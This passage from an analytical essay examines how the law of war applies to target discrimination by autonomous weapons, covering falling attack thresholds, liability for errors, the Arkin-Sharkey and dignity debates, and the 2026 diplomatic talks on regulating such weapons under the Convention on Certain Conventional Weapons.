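The answer could change if the army had good, current intelligence that only an armoured column would be on the road for the next ten minutes. That intelligence would then be the legal basis for the attack, and it would no longer hold if a bus pulled out of a side road.

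### A threshold that falls with the fuel

In the search model discussed earlier, a munition meets an average of 25 false targets for each real one. Under the best schedule with no cap on wrong attacks, it attacks at launch if a target is at least about 14 times as likely as a non-target to produce the observed score. At that threshold, the odds that the object is a real target are 14 to 25, or a 36 per cent chance. The munition therefore falls below Norway's standard from the start, and its threshold drops further after launch.

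If all the false targets are rocks and decoys, the schedule wastes munitions but does not break the law, since neither has legal protection. If they are civilian vehicles, the schedule is very hard to defend. A nearly empty battery does not make the vehicle below more likely to be military, increase the advantage of destroying it or reduce the harm of a mistake. It only means that the munition will be wasted unless it attacks, so the certainty required stays the same even under Sari's flexible standard.

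A ship's gun that lowers its threshold for firing as an unidentified object approaches is in a different position, because each second of waiting leaves less time to stop a missile and puts the crew in more danger.

The law allows some falling thresholds. If a probability of 0.90 satisfied the law in a particular place, a munition could lawfully lower its threshold from 0.98 to 0.92. Planners would have to set the lower limit before launch and program the munition to crash somewhere empty if nothing met that limit. Sari warns that if a system adjusts its own required certainty, it may be unclear whether the system is still applying a human's legal decision or making a new one.

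### Who answers for an error

Suppose tests show that a munition mistakes ambulances for army trucks in snow. An officer who has read the results launches it over a snowy road where ambulances are running, and it destroys one. The officer has probably broken the duty to take precautions, and the state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do. The officer may also have committed a war crime, but a war crime usually requires intent. Carelessness alone is not enough, though some tribunals have accepted recklessness in place of intent.

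Responsibility may also lie higher in the chain of command. In *Cutting the Cord*, US Air Force pilot Trsek (2014) points out that commanders could set a confidence threshold for each type of target, which they cannot do uniformly for human soldiers. Whoever accepts a lower threshold to hit more targets remains responsible for the extra risk, even though software applies it. A threshold can also leave better evidence than a human decision, because an order to cut it from 0.80 to 0.40 may survive in a log, whereas there is no record of how sure a gunner was.

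Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be liable for crimes by subordinates. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame Part 5*, the doctrine usually applies if an officer had information that a violation was about to happen and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. The doctrine fits poorly if no soldier did anything wrong, because a munition is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. The officer's own decision to launch is then the clearer basis for liability.

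The Institute adds that a soldier trained on one M777 howitzer can operate any other, but weapons that learn may not be so interchangeable. An officer may therefore be unable to infer much about this month's software from a good record with last month's version. Knowing that the software has changed could itself be a reason to ask for new tests.

The outcome differs if the error was unforeseeable. Suppose testers had tried the munition in snow with many ambulances and the officer had checked the road, but the munition still struck an ambulance because of a fault that nobody could reasonably have discovered. The duty to verify requires only feasible effort, so the officer may have broken no rule. If nobody else did either, the state has not violated the law of targeting, though it may still choose to compensate the victims. The law treats a soldier's reasonable mistake in much the same way.

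That defence is unlikely to work twice, because once the army learns of the fault, the next such strike is foreseeable. An army that fails to investigate cannot easily claim that it had no way of knowing. If the testers never included ambulances, even the first strike was arguably foreseeable. Article 36 of the Protocol requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, and a good review would cover such an obvious kind of protected vehicle.

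Friendly fire mostly falls outside these rules, because distinction does not protect an army's soldiers from their own side. Military discipline and national law deal with it instead, and blame can be just as hard to assign. Trsek describes how two American F-15s shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots mistook them for Soviet-made Hinds. The crew of a radar plane knew the helicopters were in the area but had not told the pilots, and the helicopters' transponders were on the wrong settings.

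## Whether discrimination failures make autonomous targeting unacceptable

The F-15 pilots who destroyed the two Black Hawks had flown past to identify them visually before firing. People make terrible identification errors, so an autonomous weapon's errors do not by themselves make it unacceptable. A critic has to show that its errors are worse than people's, or that machine targeting is wrong even when it is accurate.

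### A machine that can afford to wait

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known argument for autonomy in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argues that a soldier who waits to see whether an approaching figure is armed may die, but a robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until it is more certain, even if the delay gets it destroyed. He adds that robots feel no fear or anger, and that designers can keep them from ignoring evidence that contradicts expectations, a mistake the Vincennes crew made.

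He also cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 17 per cent of soldiers and marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and those who had lost a member of their team were more likely to report mistreating civilians. The results suggest that attrition can push people towards treating everyone as an enemy, although the survey did not measure who shot whom.

In signal detection terms, Arkin claims that a miss does less harm when nobody on your own side dies from it. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Half the people who approach a guard post are attackers, and each guard has a d' of 2 and uses the threshold that minimizes expected harm, given the values in the second column.

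| Guard | A wrong attack counts as | Attackers stopped, out of 100 | Harmless people shot, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier who may be killed | As bad as a miss | 84 | 16 |
| A robot that the army can spare | 20 times as bad | 31 | Fewer than 1 |
| One of the army's last robots | Twice as bad | 74 | 9 |
| A robot guarding sleeping soldiers | As bad as a miss | 84 | 16 |

The spare robot almost never shoots a harmless person, although its sensor is no better than the soldier's eyes, but it lets 69 of every 100 attackers past. If looking for nine seconds instead of four raises its d' from 2 to 3, as in the earlier model of observation time, it stops 69 of every 100 attackers instead of 31 and still shoots fewer than one in 100 harmless people.

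Arkin is therefore right that a machine could be more careful than a frightened soldier. But although a robot doesn't need to protect itself, a commander sets its threshold, and the commander may care a great deal about losing the robot, missing the target or leaving troops undefended. As the army runs out of robots, the third row describes its situation better than the second. The fourth row describes most air defence, where a machine protects people and has only seconds to do it.

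Expendability can even work against caution. The search munition that Kish and colleagues modelled was also expendable, and without a cap on wrong attacks, its best policy was to accept weaker evidence as its battery ran down. Armies also buy autonomous weapons partly for their speed, and waiting sacrifices that speed.

Another difficulty with Arkin's argument is that a drone pilot in a bunker doesn't have to fire in self-defence either. If the benefit comes from keeping the shooter out of danger, remote control provides it without autonomy. The argument is strongest where jamming rules out remote control and the alternative is to send soldiers. Even then, it supports only a weapon whose commander has agreed in advance to lose machines and let targets escape. The order that sets the weapon's firing threshold would show whether the commander had agreed to this.

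### What Sharkey thinks machines lack

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist and a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, answers that a machine that can wait before firing must still identify what it is looking at. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he argues that machines lack vision good enough to separate combatants from civilians, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could write as code, and the common sense to understand a situation. He gives the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

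In the first example, better recognition could make things worse, because a camera that reliably finds rifles would also pick out the children. Waiting does not help software that only checks for rifles, because ten minutes of video from the funeral would just repeat the same evidence.

Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against coded rules and blocks any that break them. This would help against an unlawful order, such as one to attack a hospital on a protected list. But the governor relies on the weapon's description of the scene. If the recognition software labels a combine harvester a tank, the governor will apply the rules for attacking a tank.

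Sharkey's objection is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2012. General-purpose AI models can now describe what people in a video are doing, and might well recognise a burial or a surrender. It is less clear that a model small enough for a cheap munition could do so through a dirty lens. The lack of a definition of a civilian also matters less if, as Wood suggests, the weapon treats everyone as a civilian until it has positive evidence otherwise.

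Many targets, such as submarines attacked by mines, do not call for the kind of judgement needed to recognise a funeral. Sharkey's case is strong against weapons that select people, especially where fighters wear no uniform, but much weaker against weapons that select warships or incoming missiles.

His argument also raises the question of whether a soldier would do better. A gunner who understands what a burial is may still not recognise one if he sees armed men through a sight for two seconds.

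### Compared with which humans?

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who reasons calmly, deliberates before killing and feels compassion for the enemy. According to research in psychology and neuroscience, fear, anger, tiredness and bias distort people's judgement, often without their noticing. Heller argues that critics therefore cannot establish human superiority by describing people at their best, though he does not conclude that machines will certainly obey the law better.

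The experiments discussed earlier mostly support him. Head and colleagues' 20 infantrymen were wrong 32 per cent of the time after watching a documentary and 48 per cent of the time after a tiring task. A machine that was wrong 40 per cent of the time would have done worse than the men after the documentary but better than them after the tiring task.

Advocates of autonomous weapons can also make an unfair comparison if they compare an imaginary weapon, with clean sensors, familiar terrain and accurate confidence scores, with a real, exhausted soldier. A fair comparison would give both the same smoke, the same deadline and the same losses. Few such trials are public. Human analysts did better than Maven in Bloomberg's 2024 figures, but those figures give little indication of how either performs after a month of fighting.

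Whether a machine discriminates better than a human depends as much on the task as on the human chosen for comparison. Suppose a soldier and a machine each meet 1,000 non-targets: 980 civilian vehicles and 20 people trying to surrender. The soldier wrongly attacks 5 per cent of the vehicles and 10 per cent of the people, which makes 51 wrong attacks. The machine wrongly attacks only 2 per cent of the vehicles, but it cannot recognise surrender and attacks all 20 people, which makes about 40. The machine makes fewer wrong attacks overall but attacks ten times as many people who are trying to surrender.

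Error rates also leave out the number of attacks. If a cheap autonomous weapon cuts the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent but lets an army carry out 1,000 attacks instead of 100, wrong attacks rise from 10 to 50. Some of the extra attacks may be worthwhile, but the lower error rate doesn't show that civilians are safer.

Armies have options besides leaving the decision to a person or a machine alone. A person can check the software's choice, software can warn a person about a shepherd walking into view, or an army can call off an attack when neither can tell whether the target is valid. An autonomous weapon that outperforms a tired gunner may still do worse than a gunner with a working link to headquarters, which several of the air defence crews lacked.

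### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Even if people and machines had equal error rates, their errors could follow different patterns. Paul Scharre, in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), warns that every copy of an autonomous weapon may fail in the same way and do a lot of damage before anyone intervenes.

Suppose 1,000 soldiers each meet one civilian and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of shooting. On average they will shoot ten civilians, and they will almost never shoot more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 munitions each meet one civilian and share a flaw that has a 1 per cent chance of appearing on any given day, for example because of an unusual kind of frost. The average is again ten, but on 99 days out of 100 the munitions attack nobody, and on the other day they attack all 1,000 civilians.

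There are good reasons to consider the second pattern worse. A thousand casualties at once can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a whole community, and mistaken attacks on another country's forces could start a war. An enemy who discovers the flaw can trigger it on purpose. Testers may also miss it if they never ran a trial in that kind of frost. A group of soldiers usually includes someone who hesitates or objects.

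But a shared flaw is easier to correct. If the army launches 100 munitions a day and inspects the results each evening, it can ground the rest after the first bad day. In the example, this cuts the average number of wrong attacks from ten to one, assuming the flaw would affect every day of the campaign or none. Stopping after the first mistake would help much less with soldiers, because their errors have no common cause. Engineers can also correct every weapon with one software fix, while each new recruit has to learn from the beginning.

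This advantage disappears if the army launches all the munitions together, or if they have no video link and nobody visits the strike sites. It also shrinks as losses mount, because a unit about to be overrun is unlikely to ground its remaining weapons while someone investigates.

Human errors are not fully independent either. Patriot crews went through the same training, which taught them to trust the system, and soldiers in a unit can act on the same rumour, grievance or unlawful order. The difference between human and machine errors is therefore one of degree, though software can spread a mistake faster and more exactly than a training course can.

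### Which objections better technology could meet

A model trained on snowy images may recognise tanks in snow, so an objection based on Maven's performance in 2022 could be out of date within a year. Better sensors, calibrated confidence scores and more varied testing could also reduce errors on wrecks, decoys and unusual vehicles, although an enemy will keep looking for new ways to fool the weapons.

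Failures to recognise surrender and injury can be partly fixed. Software could learn to recognise raised hands, and a munition could carry a loudspeaker or circle for longer before diving. Those changes add expense and weight and take time, and some wounds will never show on a camera.

Better target recognition cannot be used to determine whether the men in a car near a raid are farm labourers. It also does not help when the order is to attack every vehicle on the road, or when a commander has set the threshold for attack very low. People choose the orders and thresholds, so rules on the use of weapons can address problems with them that engineering mostly cannot.

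Better technology also does not settle the question of responsibility, since even a very accurate weapon may have a fault nobody could have foreseen. People disagree about whether compensation and an inquiry are enough when the law holds no individual liable.

### Dying by profile

The dignity argument would apply even to a weapon that never misidentified anyone. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised it in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. On this view, anyone who takes a life owes it to the victim to consider whether that person should die. A machine can match a person to a profile, but it cannot understand what death is or decide to show mercy. The wrong is the same whether the victim is a civilian or an enemy soldier who may lawfully be killed.

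Heller's criticism also applies here, since many soldiers kill without such deliberation. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't consider the individuals there, and a soldier who shoots at a muzzle flash may never see a face. If deliberation about each victim is essential, much of ordinary warfare is also unacceptable.

A defender can accept that conclusion, or reply that the artillery crew at least chose where and when to fire. But somebody also chose to launch the autonomous weapon. The clearest remaining difference is that the autonomous weapon singles out a particular person whom no human ever considered. Testing cannot settle whether this makes the death worse than one from an unguided shell, because that is a moral question.

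The dignity argument is hardest to defend when machines would kill fewer civilians than human crews. Suppose that in some battles, human crews would kill ten civilians by mistake and machines would kill three. Someone who still insists on human crews has to accept seven more civilian deaths to protect the dignity of those who are killed. Some philosophers would accept this, just as many people reject torture even when it might save lives. Others would say that saving the seven matters more.

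The argument also gives no reason to object to a gun that destroys missiles, and little reason to object to a weapon that attacks unmanned radars.

### The risk of resting a ban on poor discrimination

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer support a prohibition, but in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) they advise campaigners not to base their case mainly on the claim that machines cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. That argument weakens if the technology improves, and governments can answer it by promising better weapons. Rosert and Sauer recommend putting human dignity first, because a violation of dignity does not depend on how accurate the weapon is.

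The argument that autonomous weapons are unacceptable because they cannot reliably tell targets from non-targets could turn against its advocates. The law requires attackers to choose feasible methods that minimise civilian harm, so if autonomous weapons proved more accurate than people, a government could argue that it had a duty to use them. Campaigners used the charge of indiscriminate effects very successfully against landmines, whose triggers cannot learn to recognise civilians, but software updates could make autonomous weapons better at doing so.

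This advice is sound for claims such as "AI cannot recognise a tank in snow", but it applies less well to failures that better recognition does not fix. Poor discrimination can be grounds for banning attacks on whatever moves in an area, or weapons that pick out people by appearance, even if computer vision improves.

Dignity also has a practical weakness as a campaign argument, because governments that want these weapons can disagree about what dignity requires, whereas they already accept that they must distinguish civilians from combatants. Negotiators in Geneva had trouble keeping either idea in the text they debated in 2026.

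### What the Red Cross, campaigners and governments want

Those negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict, such as lasers designed to blind people. A protocol binds only the states that join it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a new protocol with two bans and a set of limits. One ban would cover weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The other would cover weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that it is difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which a weapon that targets people would not create a significant risk to civilians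 and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It adds that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire such weapons.

For the remaining autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. This rules out objects that become military objectives only because of how they are used. A bus carrying soldiers, for example, may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

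These proposals would limit software to the tasks where a target's appearance is the best evidence of its status. They would have prohibited the reported attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, since propane tanks are not military by nature. They would also stop an army from using autonomous weapons against requisitioned trucks, which can be among the most useful targets in a long war. They would not prevent a munition from mistaking a tractor for a tank.

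The campaign group Stop Killer Robots likewise wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and regulates the rest. The UN secretary-general has called for a similar combination, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). By the middle of the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

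Russia sees no need for new restrictions. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law fully applies and that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war, a position close to Arkin's. Turkey said that the agreed references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript.

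The United States prefers an agreement that is not legally binding. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, summarises an American paper of 4 November, which argued that states could update a non-binding agreement as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. The paper also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians when used well.

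Other governments fall between these positions. In the September transcript, India warned against stigmatising new technology and wanted more time for discussion. Japan wanted rules that the major powers could agree on. France was ready to negotiate but would accept a different mandate if that kept everyone in the talks. Switzerland still aimed for a binding agreement and was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle anything.

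The strongest argument for patience with the talks is that a treaty without Russia, the United States and China would not bind some of the states most likely to use these weapons. But any of the three can block an agreement while the talks require consensus, which is the strongest argument against waiting. An army that ignores the present ban on attacking civilians may ignore a new treaty too, but clearer rules could restrain armies that want to obey the law but disagree about what it requires.

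### The expert group's text of September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts met for 30 days over three years before adopting its report by consensus. The non-binding report contains a definition of an autonomous weapon and a set of "elements" for a future agreement.

Under the elements, as reported by 日本時事新聞, states are to keep the weapons under responsible human command and limit the target types, duration, area and scale of each operation. They should be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible, and should guard against biased data and automation bias. They cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

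These measures are relevant to several of the failures described earlier. A limit on area and duration reduces the number of non-targets a weapon encounters, and a limit on target types could rule out an order to attack everything that moves. But under the elements, states decide how tight the limits should be.

The ICRC noted in August that the group's July draft had required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day of the talks. They reportedly removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement for humans to review military targets that AI had identified.

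The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with closed meetings, and neither government answered its questions. Austria publicly complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, which supports the Post's general account. Panama also regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control.

The chair told the September meeting that the measures for reducing risk still rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of the weapons in different circumstances. This is less demanding than requiring the weapons to be reliable, because people can understand a weapon that is unreliable. A commander may know that only 28 per cent of the objects a munition classifies as targets will be real ones, and that knowledge should keep the commander from using it on a crowded road.

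Losing the human review may matter less than it seems, because a hurried reviewer can approve nearly everything. Requiring an informed reviewer with time and separate evidence would have been more useful, but harder to negotiate.

France listed subjects that the text leaves for later, including legal reviews of modified systems, technical requirements for tests, and limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. The legal reviews could cover a model that engineers retrain overnight. The limits on changing mission parameters could cover a munition that lowers its threshold as its battery runs down. The United States also named the review of modifications as unfinished work, so that gap may be one of the easier ones to close.

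The text could also apply to software that only supplies information. Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that earlier drafts covered components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final one covers a combination of parts "operating together". A sensor network might therefore count as part of the weapon merely because it can contribute to an autonomous attack. It could then be subject to the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, though Sari finds it unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

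Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The convention's review conference in November was to decide the next step.

### The review conference of November 2026

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution urging the convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained. The vote showed how isolated the opponents were, but the Assembly cannot order the parties to negotiate, and the parties make decisions by consensus.

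The conference met in Geneva from 16 November. 日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the final document.

| | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
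| Decision | An instrument whose legal status is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty gave way in stages as the talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. At about two in the morning, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed, reportedly because Russia objected to both.

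Løvold favours a treaty and was reporting on a closed meeting. The final document does not name the states that objected. But JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition, which fits the positions both governments had taken in public.

The conference endorsed the experts' elements. It also asked the group to write an instrument, whereas the previous mandate covered only the elements of one. The group will meet in March and August 2027 and must recommend by 2028 whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Any party can block that recommendation.

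This means no new rule on target discrimination will take effect under the convention before 2028. The law of war still applies in full, but states will keep deciding for themselves how certain a target's identification must be before a weapon attacks, how to test the weapon, and whether it may attack people.

The group's new mandate requires it to specify how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, a task that the United States supports. The group could usefully narrow the gap between governments that demand more information at the slightest doubt and those that accept a good-faith belief. It could also agree that a weapon may not lower its own threshold during a mission. It could take both steps without a ban, but only with Russia's consent.

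Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue one outside the convention, where no single government could veto it. South Africa and South Korea, which want the talks to continue under the convention, warned in September that separate processes could divide the effort. A treaty made elsewhere could include the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people. But it would bind Russia only if Russia joined, and Russian drones have already been attacking Ukrainian cities without a pilot.
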